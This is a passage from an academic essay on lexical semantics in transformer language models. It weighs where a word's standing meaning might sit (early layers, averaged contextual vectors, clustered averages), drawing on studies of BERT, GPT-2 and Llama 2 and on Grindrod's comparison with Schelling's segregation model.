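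Either way, Westera and Boleda's "first layer of weights" is the wrong place to look for the standing meaning of "unhappiness". A defender of their view can place it a few layers later, where the model has assembled the word but has used little of the rest of the sentence. This has some support from Kaplan and colleagues, who recovered words only slightly less often when they removed the surrounding text, so the reassembled vector depends mostly on the word itself. The proposal would also cover expressions longer than a word. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) reports earlier findings that models build a single representation of names such as "Beats Music" in their early layers.

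The standing meaning is harder to delimit if it is placed above the first layer. A token's row in the first layer contains nothing from the context, but a few layers up, context has already begun to alter the vector. The model also assembles different words at different depths, mostly after three to five layers but sometimes only after fifteen. In Kaplan and colleagues' tests on split words, the match between the vector and the intact word peaked at layer 15 of Llama 2 and then declined, possibly because the later layers turn to predicting the next token. So there is a stage at which the model has something like a standing meaning for most words, but no layer at which it has one for all of them.

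### Averaging the contextual vectors

Researchers can also look for a standing meaning by averaging a word's contextual vectors. The average is an abstraction over uses in a fuller sense than a token embedding is, because the model has already processed each use in its context. It comes closer to the meaning potentials that Hanks wanted to compute from uses someone had understood.

No single vector can replace all of a word's contextual vectors. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) reports that even the best single vector explains less than 5% of the variance in a word's contextual vectors, on average, in every layer of the three models it covers. The strong view requires only that the standing meaning be a starting point for interpretation, and it predicts that interpretations will vary. The result would be a serious problem for a view on which the standing meaning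 is all a hearer gets from a word.

Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, tested the averages on four sets of word pairs that people had rated for similarity or relatedness. The sets contain 65, 353, 999 and 3,500 pairs, and the last contains only verbs. The scores are correlations with those ratings. For the smaller BERT, each score comes from the layer that did best on that test, and the number of sentences per word is an average.

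| Vectors | 65 pairs | WordSim-353 | SimLex-999 | 3,500 verb pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Word2vec | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| BERT, about 5 sentences per word | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| BERT, about 50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| BERT, about 500 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.39 |

In the earlier comparison, static models probably did better than BERT on words out of context partly because it averaged vectors from at most ten sentences per word. Choosing the best layer for each test inflates BERT's scores, but averages from a single layer of the larger version of BERT also beat word2vec and GloVe on all four tests.

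Bommasani and colleagues also tried giving BERT each word by itself. The resulting vectors did much worse than the averages. BERT was probably never given a word in isolation during training, which supports Westera and Boleda's remark that an empty context is unusual.

With fewer sentences, the best averages came from the first quarter of BERT's layers, which fits the finding that models assemble words early. With more sentences, later layers did better, presumably because their vectors vary more from use to use and need more averaging. But the results depend heavily on the model. Averages from GPT-2, a more capable system than word2vec, did worse than word2vec on three of the four tests. GPT-2's contextual vectors reflect only the preceding words and are used to predict the next one, so their average may represent the word itself poorly. Researchers can therefore extract a good standing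 meaning at this level from some transformers, but the models themselves never compute or use the average.

Chronis and Erk (2020), in *When is a bishop not like a rook?*, represented each word with several averaged vectors. A bishop is like a rook as a chess piece and like a rabbi as a member of the clergy, and a single vector has to serve for both comparisons. They took up to 100 sentences for each word from the British National Corpus, sorted BERT's vectors for the word into clusters, and averaged each cluster. They measured the similarity of two words by the cosine between their closest pair of averages, one from each word.

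On SimLex-999 their best score was 0.61, with five clusters per word at layer 8. Bommasani and colleagues' best score from any model, using a single average vector per word, was 0.55. The gain can be seen in "cat" and "lion", whose similarity people rate at 6.75 out of 10. The predicted rating rose from 5.79 with one vector per word to 6.33 with seven, because the closest pair of clusters left out cats as pets and lions as wild animals, and kept more of what the two have in common. The clusters let each word in a pair act as context for the other, as it does when people rate the pair.

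Chronis and Erk also found that ten or fewer clusters did better than fifty. With at most 100 sentences per word, fifty clusters contain about two uses each, which is close to storing every use. They cautiously read the result as evidence for abstraction rather than exemplars. But the measure counts only the closest pair of clusters, so, as they point out, having more clusters makes it more likely that an unusual use of one word will happen to fall near an unusual use of the other. An exemplar model that activated many past uses at once, as Hintzman's does, would be less affected by such chance matches. The result fits a version of the strong view that allows clusters within a word's abstraction, but it is only weak evidence against exemplars.

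### What a working system can show

Grindrod compares the value of such models to that of Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Schelling showed how households with certain preferences about their neighbours could produce segregated housing, without claiming that any actual city had become segregated this way. Transformers likewise show that a system can use language very well when it starts with one constant vector per token and adjusts it according to context. A philosopher can no longer argue that such a system couldn't work because "rock" needs separate entries for stone and music, or because a summary of past uses could never lead to an appropriate reading of a new one.

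Someone who doubts that transformers interpret anything can still accept this much if they treat the models as simplified stand-ins for a system that does interpret, as they would treat Schelling's models. But the models don't show that people work the same way. The experiments on homonyms and Trott and Bergen's experiments suggest that people keep some meanings of a word separate, whereas a transformer starts with one vector for all of them.

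Working transformers also show that the strong view's rivals, including eliminativism, are possible. The model with pictures of characters in its table has constant vectors but no standing meanings, and Llama 2 handles "unhappiness" although its table has no row for the word.

Grindrod hopes that models trained on roughly as much language as a child hears will allow closer comparisons with human learners. Training on this amount would remove one large difference between the two, but a transformer would still have a table with one row per token, because its designers build the table in before training. To find out whether learners need such a table, researchers would have to train systems that can work without one and see whether something like it develops.
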